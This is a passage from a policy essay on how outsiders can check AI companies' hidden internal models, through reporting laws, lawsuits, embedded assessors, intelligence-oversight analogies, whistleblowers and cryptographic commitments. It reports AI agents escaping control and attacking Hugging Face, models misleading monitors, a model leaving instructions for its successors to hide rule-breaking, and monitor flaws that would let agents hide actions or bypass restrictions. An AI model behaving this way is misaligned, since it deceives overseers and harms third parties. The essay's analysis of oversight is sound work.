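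| Transparency report on a model | When it deploys the model, or before | Everyone | The text, with permitted redactions |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027 |

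A company never has to publish a transparency report on a model it does not release. In its framework, however, it must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around the company's own oversight. It must also comply with the framework. Readers of the framework can learn how the company intends to treat internal models, but not whether it has any or what they can do.

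The Office must restrict the quarterly summary to staff with a specific need to know, and the summary is exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason is that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

Confidentiality is only part of the weakness. SB 53 requires the Office to review incident reports and lets it pass them to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it contains no matching duty or permission for the summaries. The yearly public report also covers only incidents. A company could send four summaries a year and the Office could file them unread without either breaking the law.

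The contents are also largely up to the company. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and has them explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, and the law does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A model that a company runs for an intelligence agency could therefore fall partly or entirely outside the reports.

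SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. One consequence was that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports this gap and says that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers it a mistake. This could happen because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it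 causes death or bodily injury, and counts other harm only on the catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and a company can dispute each of these conditions.

OpenAI itself has since asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address the kind of failure that occurred in July, but it would help outsiders only if developers also had to report what their monitoring found.

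### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered internal models more broadly than California's SB 53, because its definition of "deploy" included using a frontier model, except for development and evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The main remaining differences are that New York requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours instead of 15 days and creates a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services. An office with its own staff is more likely to read the reports it receives than California's emergency agency, which mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes.

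Illinois went further in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. These auditors check the claims a company makes.

The companies have disagreed about these laws. Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse SB 53 in 2025, and Terms.Law (2026) describes it as backing a stronger bill in each new state. OpenAI has preferred that the states adopt the same standard.

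### When internal use counts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them, and internal use matters much more under the rules for systems.

A company or public body becomes subject to the rules when it places a system on the market or puts it into service. Article 3 defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use" in the Union for its intended purpose. So a welfare office that built its own tool for scoring housing benefit claims would be subject to the Act even if it never sold the tool. If the tool is high-risk, the office must meet the full set of duties once they apply.

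The duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places the model on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says they should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties, and if people's rights are not affected. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, and the meaning of "essential" is open to dispute. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that AI already generated over a quarter of Google's new code. If an unreleased model writes a large part of the software a company sells, a regulator could reasonably call it essential, and the company could reply that engineers would have written the same software more slowly.

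Two research exemptions further narrow the Act's reach. The Act does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a simulation and attacks a real company does not obviously fit that definition.

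The general-purpose AI code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, details the duties for the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to assessing serious risks throughout a model's life, reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and sending the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time they place it on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The code is voluntary and explains how to comply with the Act, so it can't create legal duties that the Act doesn't contain. A company that intends to release a model has reasons to cooperate with the AI Office early, but one that plans never to release it can argue that it is not the model's "provider" and therefore has no obligations to the Office.

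State systems have firmer protection from reporting duties. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor uses them. If the police later use such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to it. Police and border systems in the non-public part of the EU register also have shorter entries than public ones. Under Article 49 as adopted in 2024, the provider of a police system can omit the usual brief description of its input data and operating logic. The supervisory bodies that can read the entry learn that the system exists and what it is for, but have to find out elsewhere how it works.

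### Registers of state systems in the United States

The US federal government publishes a list of its own AI systems. A 2020 executive order told civilian agencies to compile inventories of how they use AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Agencies update the inventories every year and post public versions. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, which had identified 227 of those uses as affecting people's rights or safety.

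The inventory lets a benefit claimant, or a journalist acting for many claimants, discover that a scoring system exists without waiting for a leak. But it omits the systems that are hardest to find out about by other means. The executive order excluded AI in defence and national security systems, AI research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. Intelligence agencies do not list their uses, and civilian agencies can withhold sensitive law enforcement information from the public versions of their inventories. The published entries don't include individual outputs, so a claimant can't learn from them whether a score affected her.

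The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the early inventories in December 2023. Of 23 agencies, 20 had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of those 20 had supplied complete information on each use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or inaccurate data. Most of these problems probably came from carelessness or confusion about what counted as AI. The auditors found them because they could question the agencies, which ordinary readers of the inventories could not do.

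### California sues OpenAI

A prosecutor can also demand information that no reporting law requires. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued on 16 November.

The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its model development and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, which legally means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The suit makes no separate claim under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so the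 state can rely on breaches of other statutes. Both legal grounds predate AI by many decades and apply to what a company does, whether or not it has released anything.

The allegations all concern internal models. The Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and told the public that it strictly controlled these sessions. OpenAI also reportedly admitted to the Office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

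OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened and would keep working with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

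The state complains at length that it could find out little. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. If that is accurate, even an official with compulsory powers had to negotiate over the contents of a hidden system's records. Unlike the reader of a quarterly summary, she can ask a judge to enforce the demand, and a lawsuit opens the way to sworn testimony and internal documents.

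The penalties requested are modest. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways that produce far larger sums. The requested court orders matter more, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up profits.

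### The value of a report that nobody can check

Suppose a regulator receives reports from 100 companies, 10 of which have a serious problem with an internal model. Four of the 10 admit it. The other six report no problem, as do the 90 companies that have none. The admissions are almost certainly true, since a company has little reason to invent a fault. But six of the 96 reports of no problem are wrong, so a company that reports no problem still has about a 6 per cent chance of having one, compared with 10 per cent before it reported. If none of the 10 admitted a problem, the regulator would learn nothing from the reports, and the chance would stay at 10 per cent.

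Under the earlier test for oversight, the total variation distance between the reports of sound and unsound companies equals the share of unsound companies that admit they are unsound, which is 0.4 here. A regulator who relies on reports alone will miss the other 60 per cent, however carefully she reads them.

Some of that silence is deliberate. If a company puts the chance of anyone discovering a false summary at 5 per cent, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of $50,000, far less than the company would lose by delaying an important project. Damage to its reputation might cost much more, and many employees would refuse to lie, but the fine does little to deter lying. Legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing raises the chance of discovery.

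Honest companies can also file false reports, because they can report only what they know. OpenAI needed a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an honest summary written during that week would have been wrong. If Mills's sources are right that the most advanced models mislead their monitors, companies will make more of these mistakes.

A report that nobody can check when it is filed can still be useful later. It records what the company claimed on a particular date, and evidence from a victim, a leak or a subpoena may later contradict it. California's case against OpenAI depends on such a comparison between what the company told the public about its safeguards and what the state says it did. Vague reports are harder to contradict, so the lack of standards for SB 53's summaries also makes them weaker as future evidence. The law requires companies to keep the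 unredacted originals of published documents for five years, but it has no such rule for the assessments behind the confidential summaries.

California could partly close these gaps. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One inexpensive change would be to let the Office of Emergency Services demand the full assessments behind a random quarter of the summaries. A company that filed four false summaries a year would then have a 68 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of having to produce the assessment behind at least one. That would deter the company only if whoever read the assessment could recognise what was wrong, which might require examining the model itself.

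## Observers admitted on the public's behalf

The surest way to check a company's report on a hidden model is to examine the model. The public cannot do this, but a delegated observer can. This is a person or body that an operator or a government admits to a hidden system on the public's behalf. Tax inspectors and financial auditors have long worked this way. The arrangement suits secrets that exist for a good reason, because a company can show a model to six researchers without showing it to competitors, and an intelligence service can explain an operation to a judge without warning the target.

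The public still sees nothing of the system. It sees what the observer publishes, and it has to decide how far to believe her.

### Judging the observer

Outsiders can judge an observer more easily than they can judge an AI system. The terms of an inspection fit on a few pages, and an operator can publish them without revealing anything about the model. The most important terms are who appoints and pays the observer, what she may see, whom she may question, what she may publish, and whether she may disclose what the operator refused her.

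There is good evidence that how auditors are appointed and paid affects what they report. In 2013 the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just under the legal limit whatever the plant was emitting. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the pay. The checks also relied on an established way to measure pollution, and nobody has an equally settled way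 to measure whether an AI model is deceptive.

A few observers who depend on the companies they assess can make all the other observers' reports less informative. Suppose that assessors catch 80 per cent of companies in breach and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the rest. The total variation distance between their reports on the two kinds of company is then 0.75. If one assessor in three needs the company's goodwill and always reports no problem, and readers don't know which one, readers hear of only 53 per cent of breaches and the distance falls to 0.5.

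An observer's access to people matters as much as access to files, because people know which files to ask for. For example, an assessor who studied only the outputs of OpenAI's agents would have no reason to ask about the on-call staff's advice in June to let the hacking test continue, but an employee who remembered it could quickly tell her.

The right to report a refusal is easy to underrate. It lets assessors inform the public about a company's risk without revealing its secrets. Suppose that assessors visit 100 companies, 10 of which have a serious problem with an internal model, and ask each for its record of monitoring failures. Eight of those 10 refuse, as do 18 of the 90 sound companies, which are worried about trade secrets. If the assessors may name the companies that refused, readers learn that a company on that list has a 31 per cent chance of having a problem (8 of 26), compared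 with less than 3 per cent for one that cooperated (2 of 74). If the assessors have to keep quiet, readers can only estimate a 10 per cent chance for every company.

### Six days on site

OpenAI admitted outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR published their report in August 2026. According to the report, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

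According to Mother Jones, the investigators first had two days on site, then six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They could not read all the material in that time, and they acknowledge in their report that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they call significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterwards that the agents' results often missed key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. He also said that the field lacks good ways to understand what many AI agents working together are doing and why.

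Such errors probably matter less for counting the agents that took part, which a person can check against the logs, than for judging what the agents were trying to achieve. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing all this, because readers would otherwise have assumed that three experts had read the evidence. The investigation also suggests that time is a condition missing from the five terms, since an observer with complete access may see less in six days than one with partial access would in six months.

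METR and Redwood also ran a different exercise at OpenAI that summer, from 21 July to 11 August. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on its devices, which stayed in the building.

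The observers found several vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and use the full permissions of the person they worked for. OpenAI told the observers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Nobody outside the company could have found these flaws from the systems' effects or electricity use, and OpenAI could not have reported them if it didn't know about them. This is the best evidence so far that delegated observers can find what other outsiders miss.

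The public learned much less from the exercise than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, more than two months after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI shortened the summary's list of problems. Both organisations said they expected more transparency next time.

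### What OpenAI promised, and what it signed

Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised on 12 September that his company would do the same.

The evaluators had their own reasons for wanting this. They had mostly tested models shortly before release, using the final checkpoint (the version saved at the end of training). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. An observer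 working inside the company can investigate all of these problems, none of which can be studied properly from a finished model alone.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to supply embedded assessors, who are delegated observers working inside an AI company for a set period under agreed terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. But each assessor's actual access depends on its own agreement. The table compares the two agreements with the most detailed public terms.

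| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four months | Six weeks from early December; a second assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Staff | Six people | People whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
| Question | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task)? |
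| Models and records | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, reasoning traces, flagged behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests; past transcripts; safety documents |
| Interviewees | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available to give context |
| Publication | Two reports, after redactions | One report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
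| Refusals | May explain the limits of its work and the effect of redactions | Will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |

Apollo has perhaps the most important task. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. Apollo will examine whether training rewards such conduct, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. To study the first question, its staff can query copies of a model from different stages of training and compare its reasoning with the rewards it received. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the work's conditions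 and limitations as essential to the pilot.

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than METR proposed. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly and to analyse internal incidents.

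The fourth organisation, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that this seems a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but because it reports mainly to OpenAI, it is improving OpenAI's oversight of itself.

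### How the agreements fare

OpenAI chose all four assessors and could decline to invite any of them back. Payment is less of a concern than in Gujarat, at least for two of them. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments either, but AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units they use to measure usage. An organisation that studies frontier models can't do much without access, so the threat of losing it may influence even an assessor that takes no payment.

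Under the interview rules, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an approved employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm an employee's claim, Apollo can say so. That gives readers some evidence, though they would not know what the claim was.

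OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad. That promise will be hard to enforce, because anyone who wants to hide an embarrassing file can usually point to a trade secret in it. The right to announce refusals protects the public better, and both Apollo and Transluce have some form of it. This is an improvement on the summer, when METR and Redwood had no such right over redactions.

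*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce access to at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, but forbids it to publish any results about such models. This restriction is the clause that matters most for hidden systems, because the public most needs a delegate to examine internal models, and the delegate can't tell the public what it finds. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. The committee may be independent of OpenAI's managers, but it isn't an outside observer because it belongs to OpenAI's own governance.

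Each of the four also has a different task. Two observers who examine the same thing can expose each other's mistakes, but if Transluce misjudges OpenAI's alignment tests, no other assessor will be checking them at the same time.

### The argument over employee-like access

Nobody claims that these terms match Altman's promise, and Transluce says explicitly that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The dispute is over how much this gap matters. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She values interviews because employees "help you find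 your blind spots."

Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to hold them, but his criticism may be the most serious. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. An assessor could find that a monitoring system works well and never learn that staff ignore its alerts. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, and that it gives them very different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

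OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they can use a procedure to get OpenAI to confirm what they hear informally. The company also presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September that includes independent assessment of safety controls. The programme may well satisfy the Accord, but it doesn't satisfy the earlier, stronger promise.

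AI companies have good reasons to limit what assessors can see. They worry that assessors will carry secrets to rivals, and some assessors work with several developers. Employees might also stop writing frankly on Slack if strangers could read it. But OpenAI has other ways to guard against leaks. Its protocols, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a secure environment on site. In the summer, OpenAI let two outsiders read internal code on machines that stayed in the building. It could use the same arrangement to let assessors search Slack for messages about a particular incident. Those messages would probably show how staff respond to warnings better than any document written for an assessor.

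### A court that hears only the government

States have used delegated observers for secret systems for much longer than AI companies have. The US Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide whether the government may conduct foreign intelligence surveillance inside the country. The Chief Justice picks its 11 members from sitting federal judges for terms of up to seven years. The agencies they oversee neither choose nor pay them, so their appointment is far more independent than that of any embedded assessor. The court can also refuse permission for surveillance, while no embedded assessor can refuse permission for what it observes.

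Its weakness is that it usually hears only from the government's lawyers, because the target can't know about the case. The judges then decide on the facts those lawyers supply.

From 2006 the court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The agency could search them only with numbers for which it had a reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to terrorism. But every day an automated system compared the incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested the agency. The government had told the court that the numbers on this list met the standard. In January 2009 the Justice Department informed the court that this was wrong, and that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers, about 11 per cent, met it.

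The court had supervised this programme for more than two and a half years without discovering the breach, and learned of it only because the government came forward. The NSA explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system, so the cause may not have been deliberate deceit. For several months afterwards, Judge Reggie Walton required the agency to seek the court's approval for each search unless a life was in immediate danger. The court could judge and intervene quite effectively once it had the facts. In 2011 another of its judges, John Bates, noted that the government had just disclosed its third substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme in less than three years. Walton told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance."

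In 2015 Congress tried to make the hearings less one-sided. The court now keeps a list of at least five outside advocates with security clearances, and it appoints one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate. An advocate can tell the judges that the government has misread a statute, but like the judges, she works from the government's account of the facts. She would have had little chance of finding 15,900 numbers that didn't belong on the alert list.

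An observer with the power to search files and question people can find errors that judges miss. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved all four. The inspector general's staff examined more than a million documents, interviewed over 100 witnesses, and found 17 significant errors or omissions. They found these even though the inspector general belonged to the department he was investigating and so looked less independent than the judges.

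### A committee that can search the files

The Dutch system combines the court's independence with the inspector general's access. A review committee, the CTIVD, oversees the country's two intelligence services. The lower house of parliament nominates the committee's members. The committee can consult the services' systems directly, require officials to answer its questions, and take evidence under oath.

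It has used these powers to examine software that the services use to automatically search and combine information about people from many open and commercial sources. In February 2022 it reported that the law lacked adequate safeguards for such tools.

The committee usually publishes its conclusions and puts state secrets in a classified annex for a parliamentary committee. The public can act on what the committee publishes. After it wrote openly about the services' large datasets, most of which concerned people who were not under investigation, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained about the datasets, though it had never seen them. In June 2022 the committee's complaints department ordered the services to delete five of them. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the complaint was a fire alarm made possible by the committee's own police patrol.

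Some rules would be hard to check even with this much access. Dutch law forbids the services to take measures against a person solely because of an automated analysis. An official who always follows the program's advice and adds a sentence of her own may appear to comply. The committee could find out whether she exercised any judgment only by questioning her or by comparing many of her decisions with the program's results.

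### A framework nobody outside can read

By contrast, the White House will not publish the updated version of its framework for voluntary government testing of frontier models, Axios reported on 4 August 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, by Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists what this conceals: which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use, who the "trusted partners" with early access are, and how the government reaches its conclusions. The results are also secret.

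Unlike the other arrangements described so far, which let the public know something about the observer, this one hides both the system and the observer, so the five questions have no public answers. Even if the testers are excellent and the government gives them everything they ask for, people outside have the same evidence they would have if the testers were incompetent, or if the administration approved its friends' models and obstructed the rest. Londoño mentions both suspicions, and says that similar questions arise when the government restricts a model, as it did with export controls on two of Anthropic's.

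Londoño accepts that some details should stay secret because they would help someone planning a cyberattack. He doesn't mention that companies could also train a model to pass the tests if they knew the exact questions, much as Volkswagen built cars to pass an emissions test. Both reasons justify hiding the questions, but not the definition of a covered model or the names of the testers. His article relies on a press report about the framework, which he had not read, so parts of the framework may be better than he fears, though he had little way to check this.

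The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a way around all of a model's safeguards) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the Institute could not properly test that version. This oversight failed, because the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Still, outsiders know exactly where the check stopped and could press for the missing test, which they can't do for a model that passed through the American framework.

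### Observers nobody appointed

Delegates who depend on the operator's choices may never see the worst of what it does, but its employees might. A whistleblower who works there already has employee-level access. She can read Slack and talk to whomever she likes, and nobody chose her to reassure the public. She may also misunderstand what she saw or bear a grudge, and she usually knows only one part of the organisation.

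Whistleblowers have sometimes had to make up for failures of official oversight. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave classified documents to journalists, which is how Americans learned that the NSA was collecting their phone records. The government declassified the story of the alert list three months later, and the reform that followed introduced outside advocates at the surveillance court. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the programme had been illegal. Snowden faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia. American law lets intelligence employees report concerns to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but it doesn't protect those who take classified material to the press.

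The chance that someone will report a breach depends on how many people know about it. If 50 employees know and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If only three know, it is 6 per cent. Fear of dismissal also lowers the chance. If it halves each person's willingness to report, the figure for 50 employees falls to 39 per cent.

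California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Contracts that forbid such reports are unlawful. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the employee monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

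An engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law. It helps less when a dangerous practice is legal. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. But many internal models may fall outside the Act, and an employee worried about one of them would have no breach of the Act to report.

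Neither Californian law lists private research organisations among those an employee may safely tell. This gap became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the incident.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the stated reason for the dismissals was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. A company is entitled to stop its staff from passing secrets to outsiders, even well-meaning ones, and if the staff shared more than it had authorised, it could reasonably regard that as misconduct. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

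The researchers have focused on what they think OpenAI is doing to the assessments. Mikita Balesni says that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He says nobody had a good answer. Korbak calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly. All three argue that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants.

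An outsider can't settle who is right about the dismissals without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. Their criticism of the assessments is easier to check against the terms that Apollo and Transluce have published, and it largely agrees with them. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could weaken those assessments. An embedded assessor needs employees to tell her things she didn't know to ask about, and OpenAI's staff have now seen three colleagues lose their jobs over what they shared with outside safety researchers. California could make employees less afraid to speak by adding independent assessors, once a company has admitted them, to the list of people employees may tell about a danger.

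## Proving facts about a system without revealing it

An embedded assessor has to see a company's secrets to check its claims, which gives the company a reason to limit what she sees. For some claims, an operator can avoid this conflict by producing evidence that outsiders can check without seeing the system. The evidence may come from cryptography or from specially designed chips.

### Inscrutability as a choice

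*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) makes the policy case for demanding such evidence. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argues that policy should not accept that some systems are inevitably inscrutable. Whoever put a system into use judged it good enough for the job and must have had some reason to think so. Outsiders can examine that reason even if nobody can follow the system's calculations. Kroll therefore wants operators to disclose their assumptions and design choices, and to build systems so that outsiders can verify properties such as fairness. He calls it malpractice to apply a learning algorithm to data without working out what the algorithm should capture.

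He doesn't think publishing source code is either necessary or sufficient for this. He is also sceptical of a right to have each decision explained, because explanations of individual decisions don't show how a system treats whole groups, and a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation.

The argument works well against secrecy. If a welfare office's model is opaque only because its supplier claims a trade secret, a legislature can demand evidence as a condition of using it. The argument is less convincing for frontier models, whose developers learn about some of their abilities and faults only after training. OpenAI, for example, did not design its agents to attack Hugging Face. Kroll could reply that running a system nobody can vouch for is also a choice. That is a good reason not to run the system, but it doesn't provide a way to prove the system safe. Existing tools prove narrower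 facts, such as which rule an operator applied or which program ran.

### Committing to a rule in advance

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2016) shows how partial transparency can be enough for oversight. Cryptography links what an operator discloses to what it keeps secret, so outsiders can check whether the operator announced a rule beforehand and applied it consistently, a property known as "procedural regularity". One of the paper's examples is the US diversity visa lottery, which offers immigrant visas to randomly chosen applicants from countries that send few migrants. In 2011 the State Department annulled a draw because a programming error had caused most of the winners to come from the first two days of entries.

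The simplest tool is a commitment. The operator runs a file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string called a digest. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest, or to reconstruct an unpredictable file from its digest. The operator publishes the digest first and the file later. When the file is released, anyone can check that it matches the digest.

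Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a procedure for airport searches that also suits a lottery. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 visas:

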